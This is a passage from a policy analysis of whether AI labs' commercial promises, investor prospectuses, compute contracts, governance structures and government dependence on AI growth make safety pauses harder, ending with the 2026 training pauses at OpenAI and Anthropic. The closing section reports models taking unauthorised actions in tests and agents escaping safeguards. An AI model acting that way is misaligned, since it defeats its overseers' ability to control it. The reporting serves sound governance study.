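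Both companies meet these legal requirements through documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and a regulator would probably find those harder to enforce.

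### Rivals and commercial promises in the texts

The labs say openly that competition affects whether they would pause. Anthropic mainly explained the third version of its policy by saying that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers "would set the pace". OpenAI, Google and Meta each wrote an exception that depends on what other companies do. None of the four wrote that it had to keep going because it had promised investors growth or customers a new model.

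Commercial pressure comes up only in passing. Anthropic admits that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and publishes them partly so that staff still pursue them. Its Responsible Scaling Officer also has to check that major contracts are consistent with its Responsible Scaling Policy. That check could stop the company from making the kind of promise Boeing made to Southwest about pilot training.

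The general silence about commercial promises is very weak evidence that they didn't matter, because a company that had weakened a safety rule to please investors would be unlikely to announce it. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that such promises had influenced Anthropic's rewrite, and a 5% chance that the company would admit it if they had. Anthropic's silence should lower their estimate only to about 49%. The rewrite came out in the same month that Anthropic raised $30 billion, but both must have taken months to prepare, and the company would have had reasons to raise money under any policy.

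Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and cites AI's benefits as one reason. His other reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this last point, he writes, "we would stop". The promise is broad, but it takes effect only if people who have staked their careers on building AI safely decide that it can't be done. The experiments on escalation suggest that such people may not take new warnings seriously enough.

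Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without arguing for it, that all will go well if everyone does their job. Amodei anticipates the charge that money drives Anthropic, writing that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but says that at other times it doesn't.

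Anthropic still promises to delay, but only when its lead is clear enough that waiting would not let a careless rival overtake it. Investors and customers would have to wait just as long without that lead, so the condition fits a worry about competition much better than a worry about breaking promises of abundance. This is better evidence than anything the labs say about their motives. But the commitment has demanded little of Anthropic so far, because the leading labs are close together and Anthropic may never have a lead large enough to trigger it.

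## Money and contracts: what AI labs owe investors and suppliers

AI labs barely mentioned investors when they wrote their safety policies. But a US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus, or S-1, describing its business, debts and major risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026, amended it in November, and began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

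### What Anthropic told investors

In a video for investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr. He added that Anthropic must manage the risks and run a viable business.

The prospectus is much gloomier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that risks take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because models do a growing share of that work, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

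Anthropic also told investors that it might pause. Sharma notes that it decides case by case whether to develop and release a model, and that its tests may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. Safety measures may slow its progress compared with rivals and reduce its revenue growth, and had already delayed one training run, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anyone who bought shares after reading these warnings has little reason to feel betrayed by a short pause. That should make A smaller in the earlier decision rule.

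But Anthropic also told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing power it has ordered (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. That was a fair reading in October, though the 14-day wait Amodei announced a month later is a small exception.

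The amendment of 2 November added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Meeting that definition is one of the two ways a model can count as "highly capable" under the company's safety policy. The promise to delay such a model could therefore soon matter, but it applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals are careful.

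### When investors can sue

US investors can't win a lawsuit just because a company's forecast was wrong. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company is generally safe from private lawsuits over a forecast if it included specific warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

Congress excluded first share sales from this protection, so it didn't cover Anthropic's sale in November. Anthropic had to rely on an older rule made by judges, who usually reject complaints about forecasts that came with specific warnings. Judges also tend to dismiss complaints about vague optimism, because no reasonable investor would rely on it, and "an age of miracles" would probably count as vague optimism.

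A false statement of fact in a prospectus exposes a company to much more legal risk. If the statement was important, buyers can recover their losses from the company even if it made an honest mistake. A company can also be liable for stating an opinion it didn't hold, or one that misled investors because it left out facts about its basis.

If Anthropic had already decided to withhold its next model when it sold the shares, but told buyers only that it might, the buyers would have a good case against it. If it made that decision two months later, after a failed test, their case would be weak because Anthropic had warned them. The law therefore makes it risky to hide a pause from investors, but not to carry one out. However, lawyers often sue after a share price falls sharply, and even a weak case costs money to defend.

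The same rules apply to what a company tells investors about its caution. If a prospectus described safety tests that the company wasn't running, shareholders could sue. This gives some legal force to B, the penalty for breaking a promise of caution. But shareholders can recover only what they lost on their shares, so they could win damages over a skipped test only if the truth came out and the share price fell.

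### Warnings as a sales pitch

After a resignation at Anthropic, a theory circulated on LinkedIn that the company's warnings were staged ahead of its listing to help sell shares. The State of AI, a website that describes the theory, accepts that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic" but thinks the details don't fit.

A more ordinary explanation for the warnings in the prospectus is that they protect the company in court. Anthropic had also been issuing similar warnings for years. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. If its bankers had believed that fear would help sell shares, they would probably have wanted the prospectus to sound more alarming.

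The State of AI expected Anthropic to describe catastrophe in terms of legal and reputational risks. Anthropic did tone down its language, but it kept the phrase "existential risks to humanity."

### Contracts for computing power

Anthropic's largest obligations are to the companies that supply its computers. The October prospectus gave no overall total, so readers added up the contracts in different ways and got up to $567 billion (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), up to $750 billion (Kahn) and roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz). Anthropic then published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

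How much a contract restricts a pause depends on its terms. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computers, although it pays only as the three companies deliver the capacity (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). By contrast, either side can leave Anthropic's contract with SpaceX after 90 days, according to the website inter.capital. Leaving would limit Anthropic's remaining bill to about $3.75 billion, on a contract worth up to $45 billion.

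| Supplier | Size | Terms that matter in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Anthropic pays for delivered capacity even if it sits idle |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | The same |
| SpaceX | $1.25bn a month until May 2029 | Either side can leave after 90 days |
| Broadcom | Up to $42bn of chip rent | Anthropic can pay with debt instead of cash |

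The Broadcom arrangement would help in a pause because Anthropic can pay its rent by issuing notes, a form of debt, instead of using cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. The rate is 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at 9%, interest would add about $3.9 billion to its debt after a year.

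Google's funding, by contrast, could make a pause harder. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract. This is the clearest case in the filings of a contract term based on expected growth. If a pause caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose the money just when its sales were falling.

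Anthropic could sign shorter contracts, but they cost more. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, and said that comparable long-term capacity was significantly cheaper. If the short-term price was 50% higher, for example, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, and Anthropic paid an extra $1.7 billion that quarter to be free to give it up. A lab that wants to be able to pause would have to accept that kind of expense while competing with labs that don't.

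It is less clear that promises of abundance led to these contracts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen about twelvefold in a year, and many companies growing that fast would order computers even if their leaders never mentioned cures. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows how much customers will want. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said it plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. Competition and ordinary sales forecasts seem to explain most of the contracts. The promises probably helped more with investors, who had given Anthropic $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and suppliers are more willing to build for a customer with that much money.

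### How long the money would last

Anthropic had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). Early reports put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted profit margin at 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. With no revenue, the combined $131 billion would cover costs at that level for almost nine quarters.

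The accounts Anthropic filed later lead to a similar estimate. It had quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. Of that, $2.0 billion was a non-cash cost from a donation programme. Its money would cover the other $15.5 billion a quarter for about 25 months.

However, this assumes that costs stay at last summer's level, and Anthropic has promised to spend far more. The payments due in the first year average $17.7 billion a quarter, more than the company's total cash costs in the third quarter. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, they average $29.3 billion a quarter.

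Salaries and other costs come on top. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that computing took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves about $4 billion a quarter for everything else. Starting in October 2026, the money would last roughly this long:

| | $131bn held in June | $212bn, including the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue, costs stay at the third-quarter level | 25 months | 41 months |
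| No revenue, contracts as signed | 16 months | 23 months |
| Revenue stays at $17bn a quarter, contracts as signed | 33 months | 47 months |

The right-hand column is a maximum, because existing shareholders could also sell in the offering and keep the proceeds. The lower rows are probably a little pessimistic, since payments are likely to rise gradually to their later average. Anthropic could also delay some payments with Broadcom's notes, and it might renegotiate or resell capacity it didn't need.

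Losing all revenue is an extreme assumption for a lab that withholds a new model, because it can keep selling its old ones. The last row is closer to a long pause in which Anthropic keeps its customers but sells them nothing new. Even that may be optimistic, because about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that agree to a minimum spend over several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly a seventh of what it owes suppliers in the first year.

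Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months, but its contracts and share price are both based on the expectation that it will soon be a much larger company. The data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that the May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the current rate. Buyers in November paid about 55% more. As in the earlier valuation example, a six-week delay would barely affect such a forecast, but permanently slower growth would invalidate it.

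### OpenAI's accounts and its decision to wait

OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus, but confidentially, so the public can't see its compute contracts in the same detail. Its reported accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It lost about $21 billion that year with every product on sale, so it would have had to keep raising money during a pause. Close to half of its costs went to Microsoft, which also owns a large stake in OpenAI. That stake could help, since it gives Microsoft a reason to accept late payment rather than bankrupt OpenAI. OpenAI has grown so fast that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what a pause would cost it now.

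In September 2026 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told Fortune, "given everything happening with safety". In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) reported that he also wanted the business to be ready and to consider how society was coping with the technology. He said OpenAI still had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry could cooperate with governments. The company had discussed pausing as models reached new levels of ability. Altman also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, in which a nonprofit oversees the business, because the company needs to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

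This suggests that Altman thinks public shareholders would make such decisions harder, although he said he felt no pressure to list. Market conditions also gave him reason to wait. In June, before these remarks, the New York Times had reported that OpenAI was leaning toward 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September. The listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

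### Who can say no at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to stop a pause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, because the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could therefore defend a costly pause in court. But the Delaware law that governs the company doesn't rank these interests, so directors could probably defend continuing too. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, because the law gives that right only to shareholders.

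Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the company's directors. It could in principle replace directors who refused to pause. But one of its four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in early October, so its directors made up only half of those serving. If the board split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026).

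The seven founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Staff receive a class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters, and they lose those shares if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

To enforce the trust's terms, outside shareholders would need 10% of the votes, not counting the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Buying that many would still probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Sharma points out that shareholders keep other legal remedies. Their simplest response to a pause they disliked would be to sell, which would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

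If public promises of abundance make it harder for Anthropic to pause, the pressure would come from suppliers' bills, staff who watch the share price, and the founders' wish to see their predictions come true. Shareholders' votes are unlikely to be the reason.

### Sharma's tests for a pause

Sharma suggests judging a lab by asking who could make it miss a revenue target. A company should first decide who has the authority to pause, what evidence would justify a pause, and what must change before work restarts. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their name and reasons before the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, so if both want to go ahead, a worried safety researcher would have to persuade the board.

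The company also needs money to sustain the pause. When finance chiefs model the 90-day delay that Sharma recommends, they should include its effect on cash, staff pay and the forecasts given to investors. Anthropic could afford such a delay even if it earned no revenue. Its contract payments and other costs over 90 days come to about $21 billion. It could set aside that amount from the November share sale and still have about three-quarters of the proceeds, provided that most of the proceeds went to the company.

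Finally, bypassing a safeguard should have consequences. Sharma recommends a prompt report to a board committee, a plan to correct the problem, and clear penalties for an unauthorised override. Customers could help by negotiating a right to leave if a lab weakens the protections it promised them. Penalties are difficult to guarantee at Anthropic because the chief executive is the person most likely to override a pause. The board could punish him, but he and the other founders could, with employees' support, overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

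## Governments and voters who count on AI growth

Shareholders have little power to stop Anthropic from pausing, but a government could make a pause expensive for any lab, for instance by cancelling its contracts. Officials would have a motive to do so if they relied on AI for economic growth, tax revenue or votes. Promises of abundance matter here only if officials came to rely on AI partly because of them. Heavy spending by companies or fear of falling behind China might have led officials to rely on AI anyway.

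### How much AI adds to growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter (Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Business investment grew at a 12.7% rate, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. President Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well" (Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

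Estimates of AI's share of this growth vary widely. The investment firm Apollo's note *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributed about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI investment. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported a much lower share in August. The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, thinks the effect is smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he estimated that the data centre boom alone had made the economy only about 0.3% larger than it would otherwise have been.

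Imports explain much of the disagreement. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that goes on foreign equipment, US output rises by only $25 at first. Furman found that by the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reached a similar result from the official accounts. It found that third-quarter investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, though this comparison excludes data centre construction.

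Apollo's figure appears to count investment before subtracting imports. If three-quarters of that investment had come from abroad, AI would have added about 0.3 points, or 16% of growth. The true figure is probably higher, because Apollo included software, much of which American companies write in the US. Furman also asked a different question, using a forecasting model used by Federal Reserve staff to compare the economy with one that had no boom, and allowing for the Fed raising interest rates in response.

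In the same model, an end to both the boom and the rise in AI shares would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. A president would not welcome that, but it would be far short of a recession. The model assumes that a slump lowers growth by as much as a boom raises it, but a financial panic could do more damage.

One lab's pause would affect growth far less. If a lab accounted for a tenth of the boom and its share of spending stopped for six weeks, growth that year would fall, by simple proportion, by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The effect would be even smaller for a lab like Anthropic, which would have to keep paying for computers it wasn't using. So officials have little economic reason to fear a short pause by one lab, unless it changes what investors expect from all labs.

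### Share prices

Investors' expectations matter to the economy because shareholders spend more when their shares rise in value. When Furman added the stock market boom to his model, the effect on GDP doubled to 0.6%. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) likewise attributes strong consumer spending largely to share gains among better-off households, since total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year.

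A few companies produced much of those gains. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained nearly $32 trillion in value after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and ten companies connected with AI accounted for more than half of that, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on an analysis by Bloomberg. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, found that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the index. That list is broad enough to include eight utilities, and many of the companies on it would be large without AI.

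Bloomberg also examined more than 70 pension funds and found that about 44% of their shareholdings, worth $610 billion, were in technology companies. If technology shares fell by 10%, these funds would lose $61 billion, or a little over 4% of their shareholdings. This gives even an official who has never read Amodei's essays a reason to worry about AI companies. Promises about future growth probably have the most influence through such holdings.

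The November 2026 midterm elections gave some idea of how investors might react to a political slowdown. Democrats won control of Congress, and voters passed most of 41 local measures meant to slow the building of data centres. Two days after the vote, US shares lost roughly $3 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Chip makers' shares fell especially hard. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) and *Dow sheds more than 1,800 points as midterm results spur investor exodus* (CBS News) both linked the fall to the election results.

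Politics was probably only part of the cause. Shares had risen the day after the vote, when investors already knew most of the results, and some technology companies had since reported weak earnings. The first day of the fall may be more informative. Vistra, which generates electricity, fell 14%, and Vertiv, which equips data centres, fell 13%, while some of the biggest companies that pay for data centres rose. Investors seem to have thought at first that a slowdown would hurt suppliers but save their customers money. By the second day, the largest technology companies were falling too.

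The $3 trillion loss equaled about a tenth of the S&P 500's gain since ChatGPT's release, and confidence recovered enough for Anthropic to hold a record share sale two weeks later. Still, a president who cites growth and share prices as proof of success would not want another day of such losses.

Other countries may depend on the boom more than the United States does, because the imports that reduce the boom's effect on American output are their exports. South Korea and Taiwan both make chips, and their main share indexes fell by 5.3% and 3.2% before American markets opened that Thursday.

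### What governments have staked on AI

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the clearest sign that officials have acted on the promise of abundance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) announced a "new era of discovery", much as Hassabis has promised. The order told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a system that can run experiments with AI. This resembles van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, but the government owns the laboratories and the data, so an AI lab that withheld its newest model for six weeks might barely affect the programme.

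Trump's government has also tried to remove obstacles for AI companies. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for ending burdensome regulations, and that December he signed an order against state laws he considered costly and inconsistent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents both as achievements. Trump's executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits his deregulation with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment". Because Trump has claimed the boom as his own work, he will find it harder to blame the labs if it ends.

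Stargate, a data centre venture announced in January 2025, relies mainly on money from companies. OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to put in $100 billion, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies. The government helps the industry in other ways. In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites where companies could quickly build data centres, and Trump used the industry's demand for electricity to justify more coal mining.

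Many US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. At a 6% rate, a state gives up $600 million on $10 billion of computers in return for construction work, a few permanent jobs and later property taxes. If a lab paused, the state would still get most of these benefits, because the owner would owe property tax even on an idle building. The state would lose more from a long slump in which companies cancelled the next data centre.

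Governments could depend on AI much more directly if they used it to fund people's incomes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei thinks AI might produce extremely fast growth but also lasting unemployment. He suggests that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could then fund a basic income. Altman's 2021 plan for a yearly payment to every adult would work similarly. If such a scheme paid $1,000 a month to ten million people, it would cost $120 billion a year, and a pause that cut the tax receipts by a tenth would leave a gap of $12 billion. A reserve fund could cover that gap if the government built it before a pause was needed.

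### How the White House has responded to safety concerns

At the end of September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

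Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord has no legal force. An auditor might find a dangerous model, but nobody could use the accord to make the lab withhold it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. When Trump unveiled the accord, he also backed building more data centres (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). The government evidently wants safer AI, as long as safety measures don't slow construction.

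Amodei wants the government to go further. His June essay proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. This would reduce several of the drawbacks of pausing in the earlier decision rule. Rivals would face the same tests, so R would fall, and investors would have less reason to accuse the lab of breaking its word. However, he bases his proposal on the FAA, which never stopped the supersonic airliner and was slow to ground the 737 MAX.

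Labs that argue for caution also risk punishment. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. Trump had attacked Amodei in a September post, calling him a "perfect little angel". Anthropic told investors it expected to keep speaking out anyway.

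A company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so the warning alone is weak evidence that retaliation is likely. But Anthropic also listed disputes already under way, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. It attributed the political risk to its public positions and its executives' statements, rather than to any failure to deliver promised growth. A lab could face such hostility without promising abundance, so most of it doesn't belong in A.

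### Whether the industry is too big to fail

The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies are making themselves too important for governments to let them fail. Labs chose to improve their models mainly by making them larger, which requires enormous spending. That spending pushed up the stock market, so a failure would now hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Governments therefore support the industry, and the new data centres and power plants entrench the largest companies. AI Now compares this to a bailout, but of an industry whose value to the public is less proven than that of banks or carmakers. It also argues that this path wasn't inevitable, since the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models in early 2025 with far fewer resources.

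Events since then support part of this argument. The stock market has become more dependent on AI, and the federal government has offered land, energy and looser rules. But none of these measures rescues a failing company. If officials thought Anthropic's failure would bring down the economy, they would probably be more careful about labelling it a security risk just before it sold shares. Furman's estimates also suggest the economy could avoid a recession if the boom ended. There is little sign that any single lab is too important for the government to abandon, though the industry as a whole may be.

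A lab that is too big to fail is also not necessarily too big to pause. If a government guaranteed the lab's bills, K would fall and the lab might be able to afford a pause. Congress did something similar after the fact when it compensated the companies that had invested in the supersonic airliner. But officials who expected to pay a lab's bills would have a strong reason to discourage a pause. A guarantee would help only if the government agreed in advance to honour it when a lab stopped for safety.

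### Voters who have seen little of the abundance

Most of the 41 measures against rapid data centre construction passed, with notable success in Ohio. CBS News' *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* reported that concern over AI also helped drive votes for change in the midterms. Voters would probably have welcomed data centres if they had come to count on AI making them rich.

These votes are a rough guide to opinion about a pause. Opponents of data centres tend to put measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so the results may exaggerate national opposition. People can also vote against a noisy data centre nearby and still want the newest chatbot. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely a way of expressing wider economic fears. If he is right, Anthropic's pledge to cover increases in electricity prices will win over few opponents, and telling them that AI will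 create great wealth may not help either, because they doubt they will get any of it.

They have some grounds for doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small, though they think it will probably become large. They also found that the boom had raised prices enough to affect headline inflation. Baker notes that mortgage rates have risen by more than a percentage point in a year and that home building has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Economists disagree about how much of the rise in interest rates is due to AI, but Furman expects higher rates to hold back housing. He also found that spending on new factories had fallen by 22% over a year. A voter who wants to buy a house or works in construction outside the AI industry might do better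 if the boom slowed.

A lab that paused would therefore lose little support among these voters for breaking its promise, and some might think better of it. Investors would penalize it, as would officials who had claimed credit for the growth. Voters could come to object more if AI began to cure diseases, because patients would then know which treatments a pause might delay.

### Growth or rivalry with China

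American officials often justify their support for AI by the need to stay ahead of other countries, above all China. Trump's June order opens with the claim that the United States leads the world in AI, and growth comes only after that. The official text in the Federal Register (2026) also refers to enhancing "global AI dominance". According to AI Now, legislators at a 2025 hearing on data centres argued for fossil fuels by pointing out that China powers its AI with coal. A government with these aims would resist a pause even if no lab leader had mentioned abundance.

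The two motives should lead governments to object to different kinds of pause. A government that mainly fears China should be fairly relaxed about a lab that withholds a finished model from customers but keeps training the next one, since the country would keep its technical lead. A halt in training should worry it much more. For a government that mainly wants growth, the withheld model is the more immediate problem, because businesses can't use it and the lab loses sales. A pause that China verifiably joined would also satisfy a government that mainly fears China, but not one that mainly wants growth.

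Washington's behaviour so far fits both motives, increasing growth and defending against rivals. Anthropic warned investors that the Commerce Department might bring back export controls. These would reduce the company's foreign sales, and they make more sense as a defence against rivals than as a way to increase growth. Trump's pride in the quarterly growth figures and his support for more data centres fit either motive. The Genesis Mission is better evidence that a promise of abundance influenced policy, because the government justified it by the discoveries it would bring, but a president who wanted to beat China in science would also have had reason to launch it.

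## What happened when labs slowed down in 2026

In June 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was offering to stop work on its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". By early September, both labs had announced that they had paused some of their training. These pauses and those that followed in the autumn are the most direct evidence on whether promises of abundance make it harder to stop.

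### What stopped and for how long

The first pauses followed incidents in which models from both labs took unauthorised actions during tests.

| | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | To check the new safeguards on smaller runs first |
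| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Still in force on 25 September | To close a gap in its controls |
| Anthropic, November | The first training stage of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources into safety. OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold for longer. According to The Rundown AI, it was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI discovered the incident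 behind the pause.

The new safeguards failed on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training again. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried to break the system in other ways (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The pause therefore had clear conditions for ending, like the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. It probably ended within weeks, since OpenAI later described it as something it had done in September.

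Anthropic revealed its summer pause only in early September, when Nolan (2026) reported it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down again by delaying the pre-training of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

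Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it delayed pre-training for more than a month to make a new model harder to steal, according to EconoTimes. This seems to be the same delay, though Amodei gave a longer minimum length and said alignment was also a reason.

### What the slowdowns cost

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The phrase comes from an essay in favor of rules covering every lab, so OpenAI had a reason to stress the disadvantage of acting alone.

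OpenAI's own measurements suggest that it wasted very little computing power in August. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure systems because of the evidence about its skill at cyberattacks. Over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

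If a lab can use its computers for other work, it loses much less than K, the bills it has to keep paying. But that work may be less valuable, and these figures cover one week of restrictions on one class of model. They also show that restricting a single model may do little to slow a lab down.

In mid-August, with the largest run on hold, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The number of experiments is a crude measure of progress, though, because many small ones may not replace what researchers would learn from the largest run.

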